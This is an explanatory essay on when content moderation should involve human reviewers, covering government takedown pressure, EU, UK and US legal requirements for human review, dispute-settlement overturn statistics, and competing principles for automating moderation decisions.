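Employees, unlike software, can question an order, refuse it, delay it or tell a journalist about it. In the Vietnamese case, Meta temporarily restricted 23 of the 100 pages and profiles and took no action on the other 77. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com and Tumblr, lists 171 government demands in the first half of 2025. It removed content for breaking its own rules in 85% of cases and solely because of the demand in 4%, leaving about 11% in which it removed nothing.

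But people can comply with government orders as readily as software. In December 2025, Delhi police told Meta to block two AI-generated videos posted by the Congress party that appeared to show the prime minister with a billionaire. Meta found that the videos broke none of its rules but blocked them the same day. It cited the risk of losing its legal immunity for those posts and of "potential criminal penalties against Meta's local personnel", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta takes down two AI-generated video of PM Modi*.

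Threats of prosecution work because employees, unlike software, can be imprisoned. India requires large platforms to have a compliance officer who lives in the country and can face prosecution. Moving decisions to staff abroad protects the people making them, but those people may know too little about local politics to recognise an abusive order.

Resistance by a whole company has also had limited success. X's leadership refused to act on a series of Indian takedown requests and challenged the Sahyog portal in court. *How X's Failed Legal Challenge Reshapes Free Speech in India* (Gupta, 2025) explains that the court dismissed the case in September 2025 and held that a foreign company can't invoke the Indian constitution's right to free speech. X has appealed. Meta also employed people who could have objected, but according to the government's fact-checking unit, it asked for a direct software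 connection to the portal instead.

The Chinese experiment shows most clearly that human review does not in itself protect against censorship. Filters alone would have blocked supporters and critics alike and missed many posts about protests. Human reviewers enabled the state to suppress what it most wanted to suppress while letting through harmless criticism, from which it also learned which local officials were unpopular.

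The degree of automation that best resists abuse depends on whom the reviewers answer to. Where courts are independent and employees can refuse safely, human review before removal protects users because a reviewer can reject an unlawful order. If the state controls the reviewers or can jail them, their skill makes censorship more accurate, and crude software may leave more room for dissent. A capable language model controlled by such a state is worse than either, since it could detect much of what a human censor would without relying on reviewers who might refuse.

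Software that matches only identical files can't extend a government's order to new criticism, whereas a classifier or language model can restrict posts on a whole subject. But exact matching still applies a bad order to every copy it finds. A platform that has to use it would get the most from its reviewers by having them examine each order before the software searches for copies. If an order in India leads to 130 restrictions on average, half an hour spent rejecting a bad one protects as many posts as 130 successful appeals. The reviewers need a deadline that allows that half hour and an employer willing to risk the penalty for refusing. Even then, a government can threaten to block the whole service, as Vietnam did with Threads.

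## When does the law require a human decision?

India's rules require "appropriate human oversight" of automated takedowns but don't specify at what stage a person must be involved. EU law is clearer. It allows software to remove most posts by itself, but a person must be involved once the user complains. Lawyers still disagree about how much that person has to do. The table shows how the main EU rules apply to a removed post at each stage.

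| Stage | Rule | Does a person have to take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Removal in general | GDPR, Article 22 | Not if another law authorises the automated decision and protects the user |
| Removal of terrorist content found by technical tools | Terrorist content regulation | Yes, through oversight and verification |
| Action against a news outlet under a very large platform's own rules | European Media Freedom Act | Not expressly, but the outlet normally gets 24 hours to reply first |
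| Explanation to the user | DSA, Articles 14 to 17 | No, but the platform has to disclose automation |
| Complaint to the platform | DSA, Article 20(6) | Yes, at least as a supervisor |
| Complaint about a copyright removal | Copyright Directive, Article 17(9) | Yes |

### Before the post comes down

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

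The leading case on Article 22 is about credit. SCHUFA, a German agency, calculated a score for how likely a person was to repay a loan, and a bank then refused to lend to them. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The Court also treated the article as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

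This reading would make it harder for a platform to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having a moderator click "approve". If the moderator confirms nearly everything a classifier proposes, the classifier's score probably plays the "determining role" that the Court described, and the removal is legally an automated decision. But the Court set no percentage, so if a moderator overrules the software once in every ten cases, the decisions could be classified either way.

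The argument that Article 22 covers moderation has three steps. A post is personal data, because the platform can link it to an identifiable user. Scoring the post is processing. Removing it has a legal effect, because the platform is deciding that the user broke their contract, the terms of service. The first two steps are fairly safe, since the Court reads "personal data" and "processing" broadly. The third is more doubtful for small penalties. Hiding one rude comment also enforces a contract, but lawmakers probably did not have this in mind. The argument is much stronger for a ban that ends someone's income. In July 2024, an Amsterdam court applied Article 22 to moderation after X had made Danny Mekić's account, which he used professionally, harder to find.

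Even if Article 22 applies, a person doesn't have to approve each removal. The article makes an exception for automated decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The DSA arguably does this, since it accepts automated moderation and gives users reasons and a right to complain, though one could object that it only regulates automation and never expressly authorises it. A platform that lost this argument could try the exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract, but it would then have to give each affected user a right to human intervention, including users whose complaints only software has handled.

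Article 22 is stricter about decisions based on sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. These decisions require the user's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Many posts reveal such data, so a platform that automatically removes posts about religion or sexuality may need a stronger justification than one that automatically removes spam.

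The EU's AI Act adds little here, because it requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. Content moderation is not on the list of such systems, although the Commission can extend the list.

The European Media Freedom Act gives news outlets more protection. A very large platform that wants to suspend an outlet or restrict its posts under the platform's own rules must first give its reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply, or less in a crisis. This rules out instant removal in these cases and gives the platform time to have a person review the case, though the law doesn't require a person to read the reply.

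### What the user has to be told

The DSA requires platforms to explain in their terms of service how they use algorithms and human review (Article 14). They must also report on their automated tools (Article 15), tell people who report illegal content if software handles the report (Article 16), and state in each statement of reasons whether they used automation (Article 17).

The duties cover the platform's own rules as well as the law, which matters because platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 under their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

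Users learn less from disclosure than it seems, because companies use the labels so differently. A user told that a removal was "partially automated" still doesn't know whether anyone read the post. This matters if they complain, because they might want to argue that the software missed a joke or that a moderator misjudged it.

### The complaint

Under Article 20(6) of the DSA, platforms must decide users' complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means. Users can challenge a removal, a demotion, a suspension or a loss of income, and people who reported a post can challenge a decision to leave it up. They have at least six months to complain, free of charge. Small companies are generally exempt from Article 20.

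Copyright law requires human review more directly. Under Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive, a platform can be liable for what its users upload unless it gets permission from rights holders or makes serious efforts to keep unauthorised works off its service. In practice, large platforms need filters to do this. Users can complain when a platform blocks or removes an upload, and Article 17(9) makes those decisions "subject to human review".

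In *Poland v Parliament* (C-401/19), decided in April 2022, Poland asked the Court of Justice to strike down the filtering duty as a violation of free expression. The Court agreed that the duty restricts free expression, since platforms have to check uploads before anyone can see them, but upheld it because of its safeguards. A filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones would be incompatible with free expression. Platforms have to block material only after rights holders supply the relevant information, and they don't have to block it if they would need to assess its legality independently. The Court relied on the complaint procedure and its human review for uploads that a filter still blocks by mistake.

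Human review was therefore part of why the Court upheld the law, but only as a secondary safeguard. The Court didn't accept that a platform could block freely and rely on its appeals team to correct the errors. It would be difficult to defend a filter that blocked free recordings of old classical music if it was as unreliable with them as Content ID was.

However, most rights holders who use Content ID leave the video up and take its revenue, but Article 17(9) covers only blocking and removal. An uploader who loses revenue to a wrong claim may therefore have to rely on the DSA. Its complaint procedure covers restrictions on earning money but has the vaguer wording about supervision.

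### Does a person have to read every complaint?

Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue on Verfassungsblog that the DSA doesn't require staff to look at each complaint, and that qualified staff can instead supervise the system as a whole. Article 20(6) mentions only "supervision". Recital 58, part of the law's explanatory introduction, calls for complaint-handling *systems* that "are subject to human review where automated means are used".

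A later Verfassungsblog article takes the opposite view, that both the DSA and the Copyright Directive require a human case handler at the complaint stage.

The wording partly supports both readings. In the Copyright Directive, lawmakers made the individual *decisions* subject to human review, so they knew how to write such a rule and chose a softer one for the DSA, which favours Griffin and Stallman. But Article 20(6) also bars platforms from taking "decisions" solely by automated means. If software rejects 1,000 complaints and an expert checks ten of them, the expert may be supervising the system well, but the other 990 decisions still seem to be solely automated. A recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it, so the text seems to support the stricter reading somewhat more. The Court of Justice has not yet settled the question.

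Griffin and Stallman also make a practical argument, citing Evelyn Douek's view that appeals alone would overwhelm any realistically sized workforce. The Commission's figures make this doubtful for the EU, where users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems in about two years, or roughly 226,000 a day across all platforms.

- At 700 complaints per shift, about 320 moderators on duty each day could glance at every one.
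- At five minutes per complaint, it would take about 2,400.

TikTok alone has more people than that moderating for the EU. Reading every complaint properly would be possible, though it would be expensive and the work would fall unevenly across languages and companies. A better objection is that the 320 moderators would achieve very little, because they would have about 40 seconds for each complaint and reviews that short tend to turn into rubber-stamping.

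"Appropriately qualified" should therefore matter as much as "staff". The DSA doesn't define the phrase, but platforms must handle complaints in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner", so a qualified person presumably needs to know the rule and its exceptions, understand the language, and have the authority to reverse the decision. For copyright complaints, the reviewer would have to know the exceptions for quotation and parody. Griffin and Stallman add that reviewers should understand what triggered the software and be able to feed corrections back into it.

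The two readings need not lead to very different systems. A platform could let software restore posts in obvious cases but require a person to make any decision to reject a complaint. This still wouldn't satisfy the strictest reading, because granting a complaint is also a decision. It would focus human review on decisions that could go against the user who complained, though someone who had reported the post might object to software restoring it.

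### What regulators have enforced

About 30% of the 165 million appealed decisions, or almost 50 million, were reversed, so the appeals systems correct mistakes on a large scale. But we can't tell from these figures whether people made the corrections, because software can reverse decisions too.

The main enforcement case so far concerns what users could include in an appeal. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024. In October 2025, it reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not let users effectively challenge moderation decisions, because users could not explain why they disagreed or provide evidence (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta denied that it had broken the law, according to RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency rules*.

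The dispute ended in a settlement on 30 November 2026, when the Commission made Meta's commitments legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that users will get a text box for their explanation and can attach up to three files. People who want to report illegal content will reach the form in two clicks instead of the previous 11 to 20. Fakti's *Meta avoids EU fine but changes Facebook and Instagram* notes that Meta paid no fine, though a proven violation could have cost it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

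The text box could be important because most of the hard cases described earlier depend on intent or context that the post doesn't contain, and a reviewer who sees only the post again is likely to repeat the first mistake. But the announced changes cover what users can submit and not who reads it. A language model can also process the explanation, so the case leaves the meaning of Article 20(6) open while Meta is moving its review work to such models.

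### How often outside bodies disagree with platforms

A user who loses the internal appeal, or skips it, can go to an out-of-court dispute settlement body certified by a national regulator under Article 21 of the DSA. These bodies can't bind the platform, which only has to engage with them in good faith. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the closed cases.

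One of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, started with a grant from the trust that administers Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. Between October 2025 and September 2026, it received 43,000 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 74% of the cases where it could review the content, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

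The 74% covers only cases in which the Centre had seen the content, so it doesn't mean that platforms get three decisions in four wrong. Those cases made up nearly 5,000 of more than 16,800 decisions, according to The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content*. In another 10,000, the platform didn't supply the content and the user won by default. In 1,950, the Centre decided for the platform because the case fell outside the law. Platforms lost about 82% of all decisions if defaults are included, but the Centre found a mistake after seeing the content in only about 22%.

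The figure also mixes different kinds of mistake. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026), which covers an overlapping period with a lower overall rate of 59%, separates them:

| Dispute | Cases with content reviewed | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| The platform left a reported post up | over 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform removed a post | nearly 600 | 52% |
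| The platform suspended an account | fewer than 150 | 35% |

More than 70% of the reviewed cases were about posts that stayed up, so the overall rate mostly measures missed violations. For wrongful removals, the figure is 52% of fewer than 600 cases.

Even this overturn rate can't serve as an error rate, because people choose which decisions to dispute. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 2% of the removals are wrong. If 1% of the 20,000 wronged users go to a dispute body, and 0.02% of the other 980,000 users do too, the body receives 200 cases from the first group and 196 from the second. If it judged every case correctly, it would overturn about half of them, even though 98% of the platform's removals were right.

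Organisations also select cases and submit them in bulk. Three civil society groups that track hate speech accounted for more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes, and the Centre sided with them in 68% of those cases. One of the groups, the Slovak association digiQ, won 84% of its cases. Such groups know the rules and probably pick clear violations, so their success rate can't show how a typical report fares. It is still good evidence that platforms left up many Slovak posts that broke the platforms' own rules, even after the posts were reported.

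The mix of cases also changes. The Centre began accepting disputes about scams in December 2025, and in its latest figures it found violations in 86% of about 1,000 scam posts that platforms had left up. Without those cases, the overall rate would be about 71% instead of 74%, so scams explain only a little of the rise from 59%.

Platforms also influence the sample because they decide what to hand over. Google supplied two of the more than 850 pieces of content that the Centre requested in the year to September 2026. Up to March 2026, Meta had provided the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended accounts. Camille Hanson, the English teacher who lost her business account, works from Portugal and could in principle take her ban to such a body. Based on Meta's figures, the body would have about a 2% chance of seeing the evidence against her.

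Incentives could also distort the results. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) point out in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that all eleven certified bodies are free for users, while the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Bodies therefore earn more by attracting more disputes. A body that charged users a fee would lose them to the others, and Hungary's body dropped its fee of about €10 in March 2026.

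The idea for the system came partly from a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which outside dispute resolution made platforms' decisions more accurate. But users in the experiment paid a real fee, refunded only if they won, and the rulings were binding. Under the DSA, the rulings are non-binding and the fee is optional and small, so the experiment is weak evidence about the current system.

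Sullivan and colleagues work with an industry group that represents platforms on this issue, and their argument suits companies that want to pay for fewer disputes. The incentive they describe is real, but it doesn't easily explain the high overturn rates. Free access should lower the rate by attracting more weak complaints. It would raise the rate only if dispute bodies favoured users to attract their business, and there is no evidence yet that they do.

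For users, the larger problem is getting platforms to carry out decisions in their favour. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 about the removal of a nude photograph that complied with Facebook's rules because the nipples were blurred, and had it back in March 2026. But in the disputes from the three civil society groups, the Centre had sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions and knew of only a handful that they had carried out. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, prepared by outside experts and published in November 2026, concludes that the system works but depends on better cooperation. It lists the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions among five problem areas.

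### Britain and the United States

Britain's Online Safety Act doesn't require a person to decide before a removal either. Under the Act, platforms should judge whether content is illegal from the information reasonably available to them, and moderators, software or both together may make that judgement. Users can complain if a platform takes down their content as illegal, or if it uses detection software in a way its terms don't allow. The platform must respond with "appropriate action", but the Act doesn't require a person to choose it.

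Ofcom, the British regulator, goes further than the EU in recommending automation. In its first codes on illegal content, in force since March 2025, it recommends that many services use hash matching to find known images of child abuse and have human moderators review an appropriate proportion of the matches. This review is much closer to Griffin and Stallman's sampling than to a check of every removal. Companies don't have to follow the codes, but the law treats those that do as meeting the duties the codes cover. In June 2025, Ofcom proposed extending hash matching to terrorist content and intimate images shared without consent.

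British users may have a stronger claim to human review under data protection law than EU users. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22, allows more automated decisions. But it defines them as decisions without "meaningful human involvement", which makes it clearer than the EU text does that rubber-stamping doesn't count as human involvement. People affected by a significant automated decision can ask for human intervention. As in the EU, a user would have to show that losing a post or an account was significant enough.

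The United States has no general duty of human review. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over what they remove or leave up, whether a person or a program made the decision. The First Amendment also limits what lawmakers could require. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to show in its main feeds as protected expression. The case included a Texas law that gives users of large platforms an explanation and an appeal but doesn't require a person to decide the appeal. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without settling whether states can impose such procedures.

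American copyright law gives uploaders a remedy that software can carry out without a human reviewer. If an uploader formally disputes a takedown notice, the platform generally has to restore the work within 10 to 14 business days, unless the claimant goes to court. This avoids rubber-stamping because the platform doesn't judge the dispute, but the uploader has to risk a lawsuit to use the remedy.

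### The Oversight Board on disabled accounts

For users outside the EU, the closest thing to a rule on human review may be what Meta accepts voluntarily. In June 2026, the Oversight Board ruled for the first time on a permanent account ban. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers and had posted images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board upheld the ban but criticised the process (*Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*).

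The process had failed the journalist as well as the account holder. Meta did not promptly review either of the two threats. It looked again only after she complained to employees she knew, which most people who receive threats can't do. The first review after her complaint removed a post that insulted her but missed the threats.

Meta's Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments. Many came from people who had lost accounts and could not appeal or never got an explanation. Many of these users also thought that software had made the decisions without human oversight, even on appeal, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. They couldn't know this, and people with a grievance are more likely to comment. But users who can't tell whether a person was involved have a legitimate complaint, even if one was.

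The Board set out principles for all social media companies. Platforms should give detailed reasons for disabling an account, including the role of automation and of any government request. They should let users appeal in writing, and prioritise human review in "edge cases". McConnell, a Board member, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that platforms should tell users whether and how they used AI in the review and in deciding the penalty. The case was a pilot, so the Board made no formal recommendations and can't yet accept other cases about accounts.

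A demand limited to "edge cases" is more modest than Griffin and Stallman's proposal to give nearly everyone who loses an account a human contact. In *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, a comment to the Board, Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues go further and ask for mandatory human review *before* a permanent ban.

Skeadas and colleagues limit this proposal to established accounts that a person runs, because one person with a script can create hundreds of accounts per second. The limit makes the proposal practical. According to McConnell, Meta disables billions of accounts every year, many of them for good reason, and nobody could review them all. Accounts with years of posts and real followers are much rarer, and their owners have much more to lose. Skeadas and colleagues suggest that platforms consider temporary restrictions during the review to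 reduce the risk from waiting.

The Board's version lets the platform decide what counts as an edge case. If software identifies edge cases by its own confidence scores, it can miss the cases that most need human review, because models often assign high confidence to posts that human readers disagree about. Written appeals would help find these cases if the platform used the user's explanation to decide who should review them.

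## What principles have been proposed for making the choice?

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that software has to find much of the rule-breaking content on a large platform, but they disagree about who should decide what to do with it. Six principles come up repeatedly, and many people hold several of them.

Four cases help show how the principles differ. In the first, software matches an upload to a known terrorist video. In the second, a user posts a link to a scam. In the third, a user writing in a language for which the platform has few reviewers quotes a slur that a stranger has just called them. In the fourth, a news outlet faces a permanent ban.

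### A person decides

The strict form of this principle lets software find and rank posts but requires a person to judge a post before it is removed. The closest official support comes from David Kaye, as UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, an independent expert who reports to the United Nations. In *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression*, Kaye (2018) warned that automated moderation may harm human rights, partly because software has trouble assessing context. He was also concerned that trusting automated decisions too much would weaken scrutiny and make it harder for users to get a remedy.

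EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, summarised Kaye's report as finding that automated moderation impedes human rights. Kaye's own position was more qualified, as he accepted that automation can limit human bias. For example, border software can select travellers by visa status instead of appearance, although the visa data may also be biased. In a separate report to the UN Human Rights Council, Kaye (2018) asked companies to apply human rights standards at every stage of their work and be far more open about it.

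Human rights bodies have generally asked for less than the strict principle. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, wants automated tools to have human oversight and continuous evaluation, which a company could provide without having a person review each post. In the OSCE's *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom* (2025), four international free-expression monitors warned that AI moderation can cause over-removal, discrimination and censorship. They asked states to make companies assess these risks throughout a system's life, under independent scrutiny.

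The main objection to the strict principle dates back to when England required a licence for every printed book. John Milton argued that the licensers would have to be learned and judicious, but that such people would find the work tedious and unpleasant. Platforms have the same difficulty with far more material. Waiting for a person to review footage of an attack also lets it spread.

A defender can reply that checking every restriction takes far fewer people than checking every post, as the earlier arithmetic for Meta showed. A person can also be held accountable for a decision in a way that software can't. This is a good reply for most posts, but not for attack footage.

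### Choose the errors openly

In *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) argues that perfect enforcement is impossible, so platforms should decide openly which mistakes they prefer and how many they will accept. Douek contrasts this with "posts-as-trumps", where platforms consider each post much as a court would and let the speaker's right outweigh nearly everything else.

Douek proposes two principles. *Proportionality* means a platform has to justify each limit on speech, give stronger reasons for harsher limits, and use the mildest measure that works. *Probability* means the platform writes its rules with their likely error rates in mind.

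In March 2020, Facebook banned advertisements for medical masks to stop people profiting from the pandemic. Its software also blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for medical staff, but missed some scammers' advertisements. Any rule at this scale will produce both kinds of mistake. Douek thinks the useful question is how many volunteers Facebook should be willing to block to stop most of the scammers quickly.

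The choice is difficult even when everyone agrees about the harm. Cloudflare, which provides services to websites, offers its customers a tool that matches uploads to known images of child abuse. A looser match catches more altered copies but also raises more false alarms, and too many could overwhelm the people who handle reports. Cloudflare let each customer set its own threshold.

A company could use the inevitability of errors as an excuse. In August 2020, Facebook failed to remove a militia's page that called on people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Zuckerberg called this an "operational mistake". It later emerged that users had reported the militia's event 455 times, 66% of all reports about events that day. Douek replies that accepting errors is only the start of the discussion, and that nobody can judge which error rates are acceptable until platforms reveal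 how their systems perform.

Others object that a right to speak shouldn't depend on odds. Douek answers that courts make mistakes too, and that American free speech law already favors one kind of error over another by allowing almost no wrongful suppression. A platform could give speech just as much weight, as long as it did so openly.

Douek concedes that platforms are badly placed to do this weighing, since they have business interests in the outcome and no public mandate. But governments can't settle most of these questions either, because moderation moves too fast and state control of speech is dangerous. Companies therefore end up choosing which errors to accept, though they may not choose fairly.

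### Judge the system

*Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) argues that lawmakers rely too much on correcting individual errors and should focus on the decisions platforms make before anyone posts. A review on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, compares the usual view of moderation to a Roman emperor deciding a gladiator's fate with his thumb.

Appeals mostly reflect the concerns of the people who file them. The Oversight Board once reported that users appealed the removal of their own posts 20 times as often as they appealed to have someone else's post removed. Douek told Justin Hendrix (2022) on the podcast *The Sunday Show* that there was no reason to think Facebook was 20 times less accurate when it removed posts than when it left them up. Appeals therefore help people who post more than people harmed by posts.

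Some violations are also invisible in a single post. Russian accounts that tried to influence the 2016 American election shared things like Bernie Sanders colouring books, which broke no rule. The problem was that the accounts hid who they were and worked together to spread their posts.

Douek wants platforms to publish yearly moderation plans, report on whether they followed them and undergo audits. Douek would also separate the staff who enforce the rules from those who lobby governments or try to increase user numbers. If a lobbyist can persuade moderators to spare a politician's post, an appeal might correct that one decision, but separating the staff could prevent many like it.

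Kate Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, agrees that moderation is a system, but argues that individual cases are an essential part of it. In her view, presenting systems and individual cases as alternatives endangers protections that users' advocates fought hard to win. She also warns that audits can end up being for show, citing research by Ethan Bernstein suggesting that factory workers who are watched more closely may get better at hiding what they do. She is most worried by Douek's proposal that a government agency should oversee the "quality" of moderation, because nobody has defined the term and the agency could use it to control speech.

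Companies can also limit what an audit finds. According to the Dangerous Speech Project's *Content Moderation Needs Auditing at Scale, Starting with Israel and Palestine*, the rights groups Mnemonic and Access Now called for a full public audit of Facebook's moderation of the conflict, but Meta limited BSR's review to one month, May 2021.

Douek responds that refusing to define quality would be even worse, but that doesn't remove the danger of giving a government the task of defining it. The dispute over appeals seems easier to resolve, because a platform can have both audits and appeals, and each can improve the other. In the Colombian cartoon case, the unusual success of individual appeals pointed to a faulty entry in Meta's database.

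### Grade human involvement by risk

A platform could also reserve human review for decisions where a mistake matters most. In Douek's example, adding a link with more information to every post that mentions 5G needs few safeguards, but removing an entire account needs strong ones. Besides the severity of the sanction, a platform can consider whether it can undo a mistake, how much the decision depends on context, and who is speaking, which is the basis of the EU's special procedure for news outlets.

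Context can justify more removals or fewer. In the interview with Hendrix, Douek said that Facebook tightened enforcement against inflammatory posts before the trial over George Floyd's killing, accepting that it would remove more harmless posts. But after Russia invaded Ukraine, gory footage that filters might normally flag was valuable as evidence of war crimes. A crisis can therefore make both missed violations and mistaken removals more harmful, while also giving reviewers more to read.

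Grading the risk is difficult because software that misreads a post will probably also misjudge how risky the decision is. Grading it by who is speaking can also privilege some users, as Meta's cross-check list did when it favoured business partners.

These objections don't apply equally to all four factors. A platform knows how harsh a sanction is, and roughly how easily it can reverse it, without understanding the post. It can therefore require human review before such bans, as Skeadas and colleagues propose, without predicting which bans are doubtful. Status is harder to use fairly. A rule that protects anyone doing journalism is easier to defend than one based on follower numbers, but a platform would still have to decide who counts as a journalist.

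### Automate what a machine does better

Technology companies tend to favour this principle. Kaye reported in 2018 that some platforms already considered AI more accurate than people, and Meta has promised to switch to AI only where it consistently outperforms the existing system. The reasoning is attractive because a reviewer who makes more mistakes than software gives users little protection. In the interview, Douek similarly asks for evidence that appeals to a person increase accuracy. Douek might also accept more errors with material such as child abuse images to spare moderators from seeing it.

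But a machine can be "better" on average and still treat people much worse. Suppose speakers of a small language write 1,000 posts a week that contain a slur. 300 are abusive and 700 are harmless, including many that quote an insult the writer received. Reviewers can read only 200 of the posts and judge 95% of those correctly. A model flags 70% of the abusive posts and 20% of the harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Abusive posts removed | Abusive posts missed | Harmless posts removed | Total mistakes |
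|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers read 200 posts at random | 57 | 243 | 7 | 250 |
| The model removes everything it flags | 210 | 90 | 140 | 230 |
| Reviewers read 200 of the posts the model flags | 114 | 186 | 4 | 190 |

If the platform currently reviews posts at random, the model makes fewer mistakes overall and passes the test. But it also removes 20 times as many harmless posts. As with the Twitter classifiers, the model is more useful for choosing which posts reviewers read, but a platform that compares it only with current practice might never try using it that way.

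The platform might not notice the problem in its test results either. The Oversight Board warns companies not to judge models by English tests, or by combined tests that give English too much weight.

Supporters could respond by making the test stricter. They could require a model to do at least as well as people on both kinds of error in every language, and compare it with the best arrangement the platform can afford. The model in the example would fail this test. But the test could also reject a model that caught every abusive post and wrongly removed just one more post than people did, so a platform would still have to decide how to weigh the two errors.

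### Change the conditions

Some critics would rather make the choice less important. Gillespie's objection to the size of platforms suggests a case for smaller communities, whose members can moderate and are more likely to know the local slang. Douek points out that breaking up a platform leaves just as many posts to moderate. Small communities may still judge those posts better, but only if enough people are willing to moderate.

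Users can also set their own filters, as they can to some extent on Bluesky. This lets one person see nudity and another avoid it without the platform deciding for both. Filters work much less well when a post endangers someone other than the reader. For example, a woman who filters out threats against her is no safer if the people who might carry them out can still read them.

Platforms can also use milder measures than removal. Twitter reported that when it asked people whether they wanted to read an article before sharing it, 40% more of them opened it. WhatsApp reported that limits on forwarding cut the spread of viral messages by 70%. These are the companies' own figures, and they measure changes in behaviour, not in harm. Platforms still have to decide which posts to label or show to fewer people, but a mistake does less damage, so platforms can safely leave more of those decisions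 to software.

Measures milder than removal can have drawbacks. Douek cites research showing that when some false stories carry a warning, people may find stories without one more believable, whether or not those stories are true. The Oversight Board considers labels less intrusive than removal but insufficient for fake sexual images of real people, because the harm comes from others seeing and sharing the images. Reduced reach can also be harder to challenge than removal if the platform doesn't tell the user about it.

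Douek proposes testing each measure instead of assuming that it works. Sometimes the best solution may be to limit a feature. If software can't reliably moderate violent live video, for example, the harm may outweigh the benefit of letting everyone broadcast live.

### Six answers to four cases

The table applies each principle to the four cases from the start of this section. The answers follow from the arguments above, but none of the authors discusses all four cases together.

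| Principle | Known terrorist video | Scam link | Quoted slur | Ban on a news outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides | A person first checks whether it is news | A person confirms the removal | It stays up until someone who knows the language reads it | A person decides |
| Choose the errors openly | Remove it at once and publish how many news reports this affects | Remove it at once and accept some mistakes | Set and publish a limit on wrongful removals | Use strong safeguards |
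| Judge the system | Audit the database | Check a sample of removals | Compare error rates between languages | Keep lobbyists out of the decision |
| Grade by risk | Remove it at once, unless a news outlet posted it | Remove it at once | Give it priority for human review | A person decides before the ban |
| Automate what a machine does better | Automate | Automate | Automate if the model beats the few reviewers | Automate if the model makes fewer mistakes |
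| Change the conditions | Limit forwarding and live video | Warn users before they open it | Let readers filter slurs | Restrict individual posts instead |

The scam link causes little real disagreement and is among the content best suited to automation. Even someone who generally wants a person to decide could make an exception for it without giving up much.

Most of the principles also lead to strong protection for the news outlet. Permanent bans on established outlets are presumably rare, so the expense of reviewing them carefully hardly matters. The exception is the better-than-current-practice test, which could allow a fully automated ban.

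The dispute over the terrorist video is largely a factual one about how often matches come from news reports. If one match in 1,000 does, it is hard to justify leaving the other 999 online while they wait for review. If one in five does, automatic removal is much harder to defend. Between those extremes, people could agree on the numbers and still disagree about how much public exposure to the video must be prevented to justify suppressing a news report.

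The principles differ most over the quoted slur. In the example above, letting the model decide alone, instead of having reviewers read flagged posts, removes 96 more abusive posts and 136 more harmless ones. This is an improvement only to someone who thinks missing an abusive post is at least 1.4 times as bad as removing a harmless one. A better model or more reviewers would change these figures, but people could still weigh the two errors differently.

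Researchers can test whether appeals to a human reviewer make decisions more accurate, whether audits change what companies do, and whether labels reduce harm. Such tests can't settle whether a journalist deserves more protection than other users, whether a government should oversee the quality of moderation, or whether someone who loses an account is owed a hearing by another person.
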